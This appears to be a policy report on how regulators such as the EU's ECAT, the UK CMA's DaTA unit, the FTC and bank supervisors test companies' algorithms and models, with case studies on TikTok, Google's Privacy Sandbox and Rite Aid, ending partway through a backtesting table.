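On 6 November 2026, the Commission issued the preliminary findings that Article 73 requires before a decision. It accuses TikTok of breaching Articles 34 and 35, as Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* In the Commission's view, the company had not properly assessed how its feed might create or worsen the risk. It also considered TikTok's countermeasures inadequate, because refreshing the feed helped only briefly and the "not interested" button stopped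 working after a while. According to the Commission, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the button is weak because the algorithm prioritises viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on stated preferences and stop using viewing time to select videos.

TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). Article 79 gives the company at least 14 days to reply and lets it examine the Commission's file. The Commission also consults the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators. TikTok could offer binding commitments under Article 71, which might end the case without a fine. Otherwise, the Commission can adopt a non-compliance decision under Article 73 and impose a fine of up to 6% of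 worldwide turnover under Article 74. It can also order interim measures under Article 70 if users face urgent and serious harm.

Ströbele Romero (2026) points out in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* that these proceedings have no fixed deadlines. The TikTok case took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings. Officials told journalists that they had spent two and a half years developing their investigative tools, so a later case about another platform's feed might move faster.

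### How to test a feed from outside

Officials keep the specific tests they used on TikTok secret, but outside researchers have published tests of the same feed that give an idea of what such work involves. In a "sockpuppet" audit, researchers create automated accounts that imitate users. Two accounts might behave identically except that one watches videos about dogs to the end and the other skips them. If the first account then receives more dog videos, and the difference is larger than the normal variation between identical accounts, watching to the end probably affected what the algorithm recommended.

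*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier studies of this kind after three years and found that the results had changed significantly. Watching a video now had the strongest effect on later recommendations, and the effect grew when an account watched for longer or rewatched the video. When accounts liked videos or followed their creators, the feed first showed a wider range of content and then concentrated heavily on their apparent interests. The replication took about nine person-months over five months.

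The result about watching supports the Commission's account of viewing time, and the researchers have published their code and data. The result does not show that the feed harms anyone's mental health or that TikTok's countermeasures fail, which are the more contested parts of the case.

The study also shows why compelled access is useful. After the tests, the researchers examined account data they had obtained under EU privacy law. The data suggested that TikTok's recommender may have ignored likes and follows in some tests, which could have biased the results. An enforcer can demand internal records to look for such errors, while outside researchers must rely on the data they can get through the platform's privacy procedures.

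Findings about a feed can go out of date quickly. A finding that TikTok's "not interested" button does not work, for example, may need new tests after each redesign. The other charge against TikTok concerns its past risk reporting. If the company failed to assess a risk properly in a past report, that remains true however much the algorithm changes.

### ECAT's part in the main cases

The Commission had opened 19 formal proceedings under the DSA by the end of 2025. The cases against TikTok and X are the most useful for judging ECAT's role, because several of them concern recommender systems. Officials have not explained how they divided the work, so the last column of the table is inferred from the subject of each case.

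| Case | Subject | Outcome or main step | Likely need for algorithm tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Deceptive design, advertising archive, researchers' access to public data | Fine of €120 million, December 2025 | Low |
| X | Grok chatbot and recommender systems | New and extended proceedings, January 2026 | High |
| TikTok | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary findings, October 2025 | Low |
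| TikTok | Advertising transparency | Closed with binding commitments, December 2025 | Low |
| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary findings, February 2026 | Medium |
| TikTok | Protection of minors' accounts | Preliminary findings, July 2026 | Low |
| TikTok | Rabbit holes | Preliminary findings, November 2026 | High |

The fine against X was the first under the DSA. Matheson, a law firm, lists the breaches as deceptive design under Article 25(1), an inadequate advertisement archive under Article 39 and a failure to give researchers public data under Article 40(12). The deceptive design was the blue tick, which X presented as a sign of verification although anyone could buy it. Investigators could establish much of this by using the site and trying to search the archive, without testing how X ranks posts. The Commission's report on its 2025 costs records both the fine and the payment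 to ECAT but does not connect them.

The Commission began investigating X in December 2023, and its inquiry into how X ranks posts continued after the decision on the fine. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X's recommender systems and opened proceedings about Grok, the chatbot built into the service, over concerns about manipulated sexually explicit images. ECAT's skills would be more useful in this work than in the part of the case that led to the fine, but the Commission's report does not mention any ECAT tests connected with it.

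The European Commission's TikTok findings of February 2026 concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised feed (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). Verfassungsblog (2026) quotes the Commission's list of evidence: TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, its replies to requests for information, a review of scientific research and interviews with experts. ECAT's tasks include analysing risk assessments, so it could have worked on several of these items, but the list includes no technical tests of the app. Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

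The July findings are simpler. They concern default settings that expose minors' accounts too widely, according to a notice from the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority. An official could check most of those settings by opening an account.

ECAT's involvement is most likely in the rabbit hole case, which required the kind of testing the centre exists to do. But neither the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* nor Martin's report of the officials' briefing mentions ECAT. Bot Mutiny notes that the Irish media regulator supported the investigation. The "investigators" could have been ECAT's scientists, DG CONNECT's own data specialists, outside contractors or some combination.

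### Whose conclusion is it?

Outsiders therefore cannot tell the scientists' conclusions from the enforcer's. Suppose ECAT found that TikTok's feed narrows quickly for some users but that the evidence of harm to their mental health is weak. DG CONNECT could use the first result and leave out the second. There is no sign that this happened, but readers of the preliminary findings cannot rule it out.

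The Commission has good reasons for some of this secrecy. Officials say platforms could game the tests if they knew the methods. A company that recognised the Commission's test accounts, for example, could show them a more varied feed than it shows everyone else. TikTok's internal data may also contain business secrets, which Article 84 obliges officials to protect. Publishing ECAT's doubts during a case might damage an investigation that later evidence would have justified.

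These reasons do not require the Commission to hide who reached a conclusion, or to keep the scientists' reasoning secret after the case has ended. The Commission planned to publish the February findings against TikTok after removing confidential material, but had not done so when Verfassungsblog wrote about them in March. ECAT could likewise publish its technical reports once a decision was final, with the test accounts and business secrets removed.

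TikTok's right to examine the file provides another check. The company has the expertise and a strong incentive to find mistakes. But Article 79 excludes the Commission's internal documents from that right, and ECAT is part of the Commission. If ECAT's scientists wrote a memo doubting DG CONNECT's theory, it might count as internal, and neither TikTok nor the public would see it. A report from a wholly separate institute would be harder to treat as internal.

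Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, recommends moving DSA enforcement to an independent EU agency (Bruegel, 2026). If ECAT stayed in the Commission, this would separate it further from the enforcer, but outsiders would still need to see the scientists' own conclusions to check them. Requiring ECAT to publish a signed summary after every decision would address this problem more directly, without a new agency.

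### ChatGPT and frontier models

ECAT's work has begun to overlap with frontier AI through products that use it. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, and OpenAI had until the end of November to comply with the DSA's strictest rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The rules apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI must assess and reduce the function's systemic risks, submit to independent audits and provide access to data. DG CONNECT could now ask ECAT to help check whether OpenAI has done so.

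ECAT (2026) also invited studies for a workshop on 25 November 2026 on how generative AI might worsen or reduce the risks of online platforms, such as addiction and exposure to harmful content. This research concerns how products affect their users. ECAT's published list of tasks does not include evaluating what a frontier model can do, a job the AI Act gives to the EU AI Office.

In the DSA, "systemic risk" refers to harm from a service that people use. ECAT might therefore examine whether ChatGPT's search function steers a depressed teenager towards harmful material, but the DSA gives it little reason to examine whether the underlying model could break into a company's network. The remark that investigators did not need TikTok's exact algorithm would not apply to a test of hacking ability either, because the safeguards on a public model can hide its abilities.

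ECAT's access also tends to come late. The Commission can designate a service only after the service has attracted tens of millions of users, whereas AISI often tests models before their release. Article 34 partly compensates by requiring designated services to assess their risks before introducing a function that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A major change to ChatGPT's search function might therefore require a new assessment before launch, but OpenAI would carry it out, and the DSA does not require OpenAI to let ECAT test the new model first.

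## Technologists inside enforcement agencies

ECAT's scientists belong to a different department from the officials who run the European Commission's cases. At the CMA in Britain and the FTC in the United States, data scientists and engineers work for the agency that brings the case. Some join the case team and question the company alongside the agency's lawyers.

### What engineers add to a case

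Technical staff are useful as soon as an agency starts deciding what to demand from a company. When the CMA investigated how Google and Amazon deal with fake reviews, its data and technology unit, DaTA, wrote substantial parts of the requests for information, according to Hunt, the unit's founder. The requests covered a great deal of data and how the companies' detection algorithms worked. DaTA had already collected reviews from several platforms and tried to spot the suspicious ones, so it knew the strengths and weaknesses of such methods before the companies described theirs. In June 2025 Amazon gave the CMA undertakings that included better detection systems, according to the CMA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026).

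An engineer at a meeting may also notice when a company's answer is evasive. Hunt writes that DaTA staff have sometimes realised during a meeting that a company's account was technically misleading. He gives no names and was describing his own unit, but the claim is believable because some of his staff had worked as data scientists and engineers at technology companies. Their knowledge can help a company too, since the agency is more likely to recognise a good offer. Without such staff, an agency has to rely on the company to explain its own product, as Tejas Narechania of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology said of the FTC in Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*.

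Technologists can also design remedies that the agency can check. After investigating payday loans, the CMA required lenders to link to a price comparison site from their websites. DaTA wrote a program that checked the lenders' sites for the link, and the CMA wrote to lenders that had left it out. A vaguer remedy, such as a duty to help customers compare prices, would have required an official to judge every site.

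DaTA and the FTC's Office of Technology have their own managers and are separate from the legal teams, but they are not independent testing bodies, because they and the legal teams answer to the same leadership, which also decides which cases to pursue. The CMA's in-depth merger investigations are a partial exception, because an inquiry group decides the outcome. When Meta bought Giphy, a library of animated images, a DaTA data scientist worked out that Giphy's software might let Meta monitor the use of rival apps almost in real time. He advised both the case team and the inquiry group.

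### The DaTA unit

The CMA began recruiting for DaTA in October 2018, with up to seven posts. It said in the job advertisement that the unit would use the agency's legal powers to find out what companies' algorithms were doing and what authorities should do about them (CMA, 2018). The unit opened in February 2019 and had almost 50 people by June 2022. Data scientists analysed evidence, and data engineers built the systems to hold it. A technology insight team explained companies' products to the lawyers and economists, and behavioural scientists studied how the design of a website or app influences its users. The CMA's existing specialists in digital forensics and electronic documents also joined the unit.

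Only about 25 of these people worked on cases, compared with roughly 100 economists. DaTA reported to the Chief Economist, which Hunt thought had worked well. The economists already worked in case teams and could point the technologists towards cases that needed them.

The role leading this work has since become more senior. In April 2024 Karen Croxson became Chief Data, Technology and Insight Officer, with a seat on the Senior Executive Team and a role advising the Board. According to the CMA's *Chief Data, Technology and Insight Officer*, she is responsible for DaTA, for the agency's work on AI and for its internal technology. Technologists can therefore raise doubts about a case with the agency's leaders without going through the economists or the lawyers.

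DaTA's current size is unclear. The CMA employed about 1,000 people in March 2026. *Digital markets unit at UK's CMA has shrunk* (Menon, 2026) reports that its Digital Markets Unit, a separate team that oversees the largest technology companies, had lost 16% of its staff since the start of 2025. DaTA may not have shrunk in the same way, but it has lost some of the colleagues who would use its advice on those companies.

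### What worked and what failed

Hunt thought expert advice gave the unit the most value for its effort, because one or two people could change the direction of a case. In an investigation of Meta's use of advertising data, DaTA first sent technology insight advisers. The case turned out to depend on how Meta's algorithms worked, so the unit added a data scientist who had used machine learning at technology companies. He opened lines of inquiry that the team would otherwise have missed.

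DaTA's first staffing plan was a mistake. Hunt and his colleagues assumed that data scientists would enjoy joining investigations of Google and Facebook, but most wanted to write code and analyse data, while much of an investigation consists of reading documents, attending meetings and learning about a market. DaTA created the technology insight team for people with technical knowledge who wanted to do that work. It then gave the data scientists narrower tasks, such as analysing a large dataset, and excused them from many meetings.

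Recruitment was easier than Hunt had expected, partly because junior staff liked the agency's public mission. But he struggled to find people who understood technology, enjoyed qualitative work and could quickly learn competition law. Managers with all three qualities were even harder to find. A government that wants technologists to work alongside its lawyers therefore needs rarer recruits than a testing institute does, though it may need fewer of them.

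Hunt also admitted that DaTA's longer-term projects had moved too slowly. Its programmers should have shown rougher versions of their tools to case teams earlier, but the case teams had deadlines and little time to try them. A portal for documents in merger cases did succeed, cutting the wait before staff could start reading them from four days to one. It handled more than seven million documents in the review of Nvidia's proposed purchase of the chip designer Arm.

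There were so many digital cases that DaTA gave most of them only a little help, and two or three of them more. The technologists were also new to competition law, and Hunt acknowledged that this limited their influence on how a team designed its analysis at the start. That weakens the argument for placing them inside the agency, because they add little if they join a case after the team has settled on its theory.

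### Google's Privacy Sandbox: what needed testing

The CMA's investigation of Google's Privacy Sandbox shows how much technical work a single case can require. A cookie is a small piece of information that a website stores in a visitor's browser. A third-party cookie comes from another company with content on the page, often an advertising business, which can use it to recognise the same person on many sites. Google planned to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser and replace them with the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools designed to allow targeted advertising with less tracking.

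The plan would clearly benefit privacy. But Google's competitors relied on third-party cookies to sell advertising, and the CMA feared that Google would keep ways of tracking people that it denied to its competitors. Hunt estimated that advertisers spent at least $150 billion a year on open display advertising (banners and similar adverts on independent websites) through Chrome. The CMA opened its case in January 2021, before Google made the change.

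In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google to consult its competitors, not to favour its own advertising business, and to involve the CMA and the UK's privacy regulator in developing the Privacy Sandbox tools. The CMA's *Google's Privacy Sandbox commitments* (2023) explains that Google also accepted a standstill period before removing any cookies, so that the agency could act if it still had concerns. Three DaTA staff joined the case team.

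Three of the tools were suitable for measurement. Topics worked out a person's main interests from their browsing history. Protected Audience let a shop advertise to people who had recently visited its website. Attribution Reporting gave advertisers a count of the sales that followed their adverts. It combined and delayed the reports and added random noise to avoid revealing who had bought what. The CMA wanted to know how much money websites would lose if these tools replaced cookies, and whether Google would lose less than its rivals.

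### How the tests worked

Google built the experiment into Chrome by randomly assigning browsers to groups. Companies could then run an A/B test, which compares results in two groups that differ in only one respect. The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) describes four groups, which together covered about a tenth of Chrome's traffic.

| Group | Third-party cookies | Privacy Sandbox tools | Share of traffic |
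|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 | Used | Not used to target adverts | 1% |
| Treatment, first design | Present, but testers were meant to ignore them | Used | 7.5% |
| Control 2 | Blocked | Blocked | 0.25% |
| Treatment, second design | Blocked | Used | 0.75% |

The first design gave testers a large sample, but companies outside the experiment could still use cookies to bid for the same adverts. Testers who ignored the cookies competed against better-informed bidders, so the results could exaggerate the damage from losing cookies. The second design removed this problem because nobody had cookies, but some companies would have struggled to get enough data from such a small share of traffic.

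The CMA's technologists and economists worked on the testing programme, but the CMA did not run the tests. In June 2023 it published guidance on which test designs would be most informative (CMA, 2023). Google and 24 other companies sent in reports in response, all but one of which contained test results. Google offered the other companies grants towards their costs, on condition that they gave their results to the CMA.

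Websites earned about 30% less per advert shown when the Privacy Sandbox replaced cookies. In Google's own test, the fall was 27% on one of its platforms for selling adverts and 15% on another. Without the Sandbox tools, the falls would have been 13 and 3 percentage points larger. The tools also made adverts load more slowly. Other companies measured delays from 19% to around 200% longer, and Google's report contained no such comparison, according to PPC Land's *CMA reveals significant revenue decline in Privacy Sandbox testing results*.

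Criteo, an advertising company, had published a much higher estimate in *Privacy Sandbox Testing Results Show Shortfalls to Meet CMA Requirements*, that websites would lose an average of 60% of their revenue from Chrome. Criteo had a commercial interest in keeping cookies, as Google had in showing that its tools worked. The two figures also measure different things, since a website can lose revenue by showing fewer adverts as well as by earning less from each one. The CMA found that companies specialising in adverts for products people had already looked at, Criteo's traditional business, seemed to suffer more than others.

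### How the CMA read the results

The CMA's staff did their most useful work after the reports arrived. Google's headline results excluded traffic that its tools did not yet support but that it planned to support later. The CMA examined further data from Google that included this traffic, and several of those results were worse. Someone who read only Google's published summary could have seen that it left something out, but would have found it harder to judge how much that mattered.

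Google also argued that results for adverts on its own services, such as Search and YouTube, were not naturally comparable with results for adverts on other websites. The CMA considered each difference Google listed and decided that a cautious comparison was reasonable. It found some evidence that Google's own services would lose less, but YouTube's losses were larger than Search's and in the same range as those of other advertising businesses.

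In Google's test, its own buying services won more advertising space and outside buyers won less, which fitted the CMA's theory very well. The CMA gave this result little weight because Google had run the test before most other companies were ready to use the new tools. This is a good sign that technologists and economists on a case team can discount evidence that helps their side.

The tests had other faults that nobody could fully correct. Advertisers could move their spending to traffic that still had cookies, which would have been much harder after a full ban. Some testers prevented this by spending equal amounts in each group, but that concealed part of the loss to websites. The CMA concluded that the results indicated the likely effects at the time of testing, not a precise forecast. It explained each bias at length, so other experts can challenge its judgement even though they cannot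 repeat the experiment, which depended on Google's control of Chrome.

### How the case ended

In July 2024, soon after the main tests, Google abandoned its plan to remove the cookies and proposed to ask users whether they wanted to keep them. It dropped that proposal too in April 2025. When the CMA published its analysis of the tests in June 2025, the results mostly concerned a change Google no longer planned to make.

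Google asked the CMA to release it from the commitments. All 15 respondents to the CMA's consultation objected, some because Google might change its mind again, but the CMA released the commitments on 17 October 2025 (CMA (2025)). Its competition concerns had depended on Google's plan to restrict cookies, and it had found no evidence that Google still planned to do so. The test results supported the decision because they suggested that rivals would not need such weak tools while cookies remained. On the day of the release, Google announced that it was retiring all three tools that companies had tested.

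It is hard to tell how much difference the tests made. Google published its main results on the day it gave up on removing cookies, so the poor figures may have contributed to the decision, but advertisers and regulators were also putting pressure on the company. The commitments probably mattered more than any single finding, because they kept Google from removing the cookies while the CMA gathered evidence. The slow analysis therefore did less harm than it would have after a launch.

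### The FTC's technologists

The FTC has had a chief technologist since 2011, starting with Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist. The agency had few technologists over the next decade, until it created the Office of Technology in February 2023. Stephanie Nguyen, the office's first head, planned to hire about 12 people, roughly doubling the number of technologists at the agency. She wanted security engineers, data scientists, designers and experts in AI and advertising technology. Even then, the FTC would have had about half as many specialists as DaTA, although DaTA's total included its forensic and document staff.

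The agency has since shrunk. About 250 employees left in the 2025 financial year, nearly double the usual number, after the FTC offered incentives to leave, according to the FTC Office of Inspector General's *FY 2025 Report on the FTC's Top Management and Performance Challenges* (2026). The FTC employed the equivalent of 1,100 to 1,160 full-time staff for most of the 2010s and later added about 175 people, so the departures were probably close to a fifth of the workforce. Congress then cut the agency's 2026 budget by about 10%, to $383.6 million.

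These figures cover the whole agency, so the Office of Technology may have lost more or less than its share. The Inspector General reported that by February 2026 the FTC was bringing in 15 lawyers, 10 paralegals and seven statisticians from its recent job advertisements, which is not encouraging for the office. Its absence from the FTC's April 2026 list of main components is another poor sign.

The FTC still needs technical expertise and now finds some of it elsewhere in the agency. Its Bureau of Competition used in-house experts in 18 cases between 2022 and 2025, partly to save money on outside witnesses. The agency also won a $14.6 million grant for a data analysis system. A new law on intimate images shared without consent required the FTC to build a secure service for victims' reports, and the agency told the Senate it was looking for staff with the skills to enforce the law (FTC's *Testimony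 of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026)). These are specific jobs with obvious users, and they are easier to defend in a shrinking budget than a central team with broad responsibilities.

### Rite Aid's facial recognition

The FTC's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, concerned its use of facial recognition to identify suspected shoplifters. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used a system in hundreds of its stores that compared customers' faces with pictures of people the company suspected of earlier crimes, and alerted staff when it found a match. Employees then followed customers, searched them or told them to leave, sometimes in front of their families.

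The FTC's complaint of December 2023 relied heavily on the system's records. In one five-day period, a single picture produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores. One person could not have visited them all, so most of the alerts must have been wrong. An investigator could show this without seeing the algorithm's code or measuring its accuracy in a laboratory. The complaint also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

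Technical reasoning also shaped the legal theory. Besides accusing Rite Aid of harming the customers it misidentified, the FTC argued that the company had acted unfairly by failing to take reasonable precautions. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had loaded blurred and badly lit pictures into it, and had not tracked how often it was wrong. An engineer would expect a competent deployment to avoid each of these failures.

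Rite Aid settled, and the order banned it from using facial recognition for security for five years. It also had to delete the pictures and any algorithms it had developed from them. If it used a similar system again, it would have to test the system's accuracy beforehand and at least once a year afterwards. An official can check much more easily whether a company has done such tests than whether it has been "fair". Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, so nobody will make that check in this case.

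It is unclear how much of the analysis came from the Office of Technology, which was ten months old at the time of the settlement. Rite Aid had stopped using the system more than three years earlier. The case therefore suggests that technical analysis can improve a complaint and a remedy, but it is weaker evidence that such analysis can stop a harmful system quickly.

### Whether casework leaves time for general knowledge

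A unit that spends its time on cases may learn a lot about a few companies and little about the technology they share. Nguyen acknowledged this danger when the FTC created her office, saying "we can't rely on a case-by-case approach". Hunt found that advice on cases brought the highest return per staff member, so a manager with too few people will be tempted to do little else.

Both agencies, however, can study a whole market without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and they can compel companies to supply information for these studies. The best example is DaTA's work on digital advertising in 2019 and 2020. The CMA obtained a week of all UK searches on Google and Microsoft's Bing, with the text scrambled to protect privacy, and checked how many search terms the two had in common. Bing received fewer than 1% of Google's rarest searches, while Google received over 30% of Bing's. Google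 therefore had far more data for learning how to answer unusual questions. No outside researcher could have made this comparison, because it needed private data from two competitors.

The CMA learned of Google's plans for third-party cookies through the same study, which led to the Privacy Sandbox case. The study also used data from a Google experiment to estimate that websites earned about 70% less from an advert when they could not use cookies. A DaTA engineer wrote the study's appendix on online tracking, which later case teams used as a reference. In January 2021 the unit published a survey of the ways algorithms can harm consumers and competition, and Hunt says its work soon became relevant to the cases on fake reviews and on Meta's data. DaTA also reuses its code and keeps earlier versions of its code and data so that colleagues can check an analysis later.

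The objection is therefore wrong about the subjects these agencies investigate most often. General research and casework can support each other if someone protects the time for research. The objection is more persuasive about technologies that have not yet produced a case. DaTA knows a great deal about advertising, rankings and online reviews because the CMA's legal duties repeatedly led it to work on them. Those duties give it much less reason to study whether an AI model could help someone attack a power station.

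### Frontier AI developers

Both agencies have investigated frontier developers, mainly as businesses. The CMA reviewed the market for large AI models in 2023 and then examined several partnerships between developers and bigger technology companies. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation. The FTC demanded documents from OpenAI in 2023 about false statements by ChatGPT and the security of users' data. It later ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain their investments and partnerships. In September 2025 it asked seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children.

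Neither agency appears to have tested a frontier model's dangerous abilities itself. When the FTC questioned companies about their chatbots, it asked for the companies' own tests. The CMA's recent work on AI agents likewise focuses on the businesses that use them. The CMA published research on AI agents in March 2026 (CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers*), and its guidance advises businesses to test their agents before deploying them (CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*). Also in March 2026, it began investigating whether the hotel chains Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared sensitive information through another company's pricing algorithm, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*.

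The CMA can now require the largest technology companies to run tests of their algorithms, once it has given them "strategic market status" in a particular activity. This power would have been useful in the Privacy Sandbox case, where the CMA depended on commitments that Google had offered. Linklaters' *Testing how the third-party cookie will crumble* explains that the CMA can choose the data and settings for a test and enter the company's premises to watch. By March 2026 it had made three designations, covering Google's search engine and the mobile systems of Apple and Google. The search designation, made in October 2025, covered the AI summaries in Google's search results but not Gemini, its AI assistant. The CMA could therefore order a test of whether those summaries favour Google's other services, but it would need a further designation to do the same for Gemini.

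The FTC might address safety through the law on deceptive advertising. If a developer told customers that its model had passed a safety test when it had not, the FTC could demand the records and sue. Nguyen expected her office to examine companies' claims about AI products in this way. The work would probably begin with the developer's own tests, and the agency would need people who could repeat them if it suspected the results were wrong.

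## Financial supervisors who examine banks' models

Bank supervisors examine the same banks' models year after year, whether or not they suspect wrongdoing, while competition and consumer agencies usually examine an algorithm because they suspect its owner of wrongdoing. A bank must also get its supervisor's approval before using its own models to calculate required capital.

Much of the case for this arrangement is that examiners get to know a bank's models over time. An examiner who studied last year's version of a model knows which faults the bank promised to repair and can check whether it did. She can ask for data without opening a case, because banks answer supervisors' questions routinely. The bank has a reason to answer well, since it will need the same supervisor's approval for its next model. A supervisor responsible for dozens of banks can also compare how they model similar loans,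 which no single bank can do.

Supervisors keep most of what they learn about an individual bank confidential, so the public has to judge supervisors by summary statistics and by the disasters they fail to prevent. Examiners who work with the same bank for a long time may also become too sympathetic to it.

### Why a bank's model needs approval

A bank's capital is, roughly, its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators require each bank to have capital equal to at least a set percentage of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. Large banks typically use their own models to calculate part of that total.

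Suppose a bank must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets. Loans worth €100 million with a risk weight of 50% count as €50 million and require €4 million of capital. If a new model cuts the weight to 25%, the bank needs only €2 million. The loans are no safer, but the bank can now lend more or pay more to its shareholders. Banks therefore profit when the models they write underestimate risk.

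A supervisor could avoid examining banks' models by making every bank use one standard formula. But a simple formula gives the same weight to loans with quite different risks, which encourages banks to pick the riskiest loans in each category. Allowing internal models, subject to approval, is a compromise. A bank without approval has to use the standard formula, which usually demands more capital. The supervisor can realistically refuse approval because refusal is expensive for the bank but does not close it down.

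### Three teams at the ECB

The ECB supervises the largest banks in the euro area through joint supervisory teams, which combine its own staff with national supervisors. Each team follows one bank, reads its reports, meets its managers and decides what needs a closer look.

When a bank applies to use a new model, or the supervisory team doubts an old one, a separate group of inspectors goes into the bank. These specialists read the model's documentation, check the data, test the calculations and write up the faults they find. The officials who draft the decision and have to work with the bank the next year therefore do not write the technical findings.

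A third group, the ECB's enforcement and sanctions staff, handles punishment. A joint supervisory team can refer a case to them if it suspects that a bank has broken the rules. Under the regulation that set up this system in 2014, the investigators must not have helped to supervise that bank in the previous two years. Most model inspections don't lead to a referral. The bank usually gets a list of repairs with deadlines, and sometimes must hold extra capital until it has made them.

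### The state of American and British guidance

Banks need approval only for the models they use to set capital. They use many others, for example to decide who gets a loan or to detect fraud. Supervisors deal with these mainly through guidance on model risk, the danger of losing money because a model is wrong or misused.

SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter of April 2011, was the standard text in the United States for fifteen years. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text keeps the principle of "effective challenge", which means that a bank should have its models criticised by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective and the standing to get changes made.

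The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Examiners can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The Federal Reserve holds that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. That is reasonable for a small bank that cannot afford a separate department. It is riskier where the reviewer's manager wants the model approved, and the guidance warns about conflicts of interest between those who build models and those who validate them.

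SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. American Banker published a complaint that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the regulators will ask for information about banks' use of such systems.

The OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the term used in a recent executive order. The OCC suggests that controls should depend more on the harm a system could do than on how advanced it is. A simple agent that can make payments may need closer control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC presents these points as considerations for examiners, not as requirements for banks. Even so, *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports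 that examiners now ask about AI governance, AI suppliers and kill switches in every routine examination.

Examiners' questions are less useful if examiners cannot press banks on their concerns. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, arguing that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI.

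Britain has kept its model risk guidance, SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, issued it for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements, but it covers every model that informs those banks' business decisions, including models they buy and models that use AI. *SS1/23* (2023) makes independent validation one of its five principles, and the PRA expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk.

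In April 2026 the PRA clarified that a bank does not have to meet these expectations before it gets approval for a capital model. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) gives it 12 months after approval to comply. The British guidance therefore reaches fewer banks than its broad principles might suggest, but it is firmer than the American guidance about who must check a model and who is responsible for it.

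Neither country has decided how to oversee AI agents. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in July 2026 that current rules were not designed for AI that acts without direct human instruction, and that human oversight of every action was unlikely to be practical (Simmons & Simmons, *AI View*, 2026). Bank supervisors also have only indirect access to frontier models. They can question a bank about a model it rents from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the bank may never have seen the code or the training data.

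### Value at risk and the Basel backtest

Supervisors have an unusually good way to check models that estimate trading losses. These models produce a figure called value at risk, the amount that a bank's losses should not exceed over a given period, at a chosen level of confidence. If a bank's one-day value at risk is €10 million at 99% confidence, the model predicts that the bank will lose more than €10 million on only one trading day in 100. The figure does not show how much the bank will lose on that day, which could be €11 million or €500 million.

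The Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and supervisors, set out how to test this prediction in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The bank compares each day's result with the value at risk it calculated beforehand. A day on which the loss is larger is an "exception". A year has about 250 trading days, so a correct 99% model should have about 2.5 exceptions a year (1% of 250).

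Under the present standard, the bank makes two counts of exceptions, one from its actual results and one from the results it would have had if it had left its positions unchanged overnight. The higher count applies. Any day for which the bank cannot produce a figure also counts as an exception (Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*).

A correct model can still have an unlucky year. Assume that the model is exactly right and that one day's result does not affect the next. Each day then has a 1% chance of an exception, and the chance of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is

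P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*)

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. The chance of no exceptions is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. The chance of exactly one is 250 × 0.01 × 0.99^249, or 20.5%. The same formula gives 25.7% for two, 21.5% for three and 13.4% for four. These five figures add up to 89.2%, which leaves 10.8% for five or more. About one correct model in nine will therefore have at least five exceptions in a year.

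The Basel Committee sorts results into green, amber and red zones, and closer scrutiny begins at five exceptions. It multiplies the capital figure from the bank's model by a factor that rises with the number of exceptions. The last two columns of the table show the errors a supervisor would make by rejecting every model that reached a given number of exceptions.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance of rejecting a correct 99% model | Chance of accepting a model that covers only 98% of days |
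|---|---|---|---|---|
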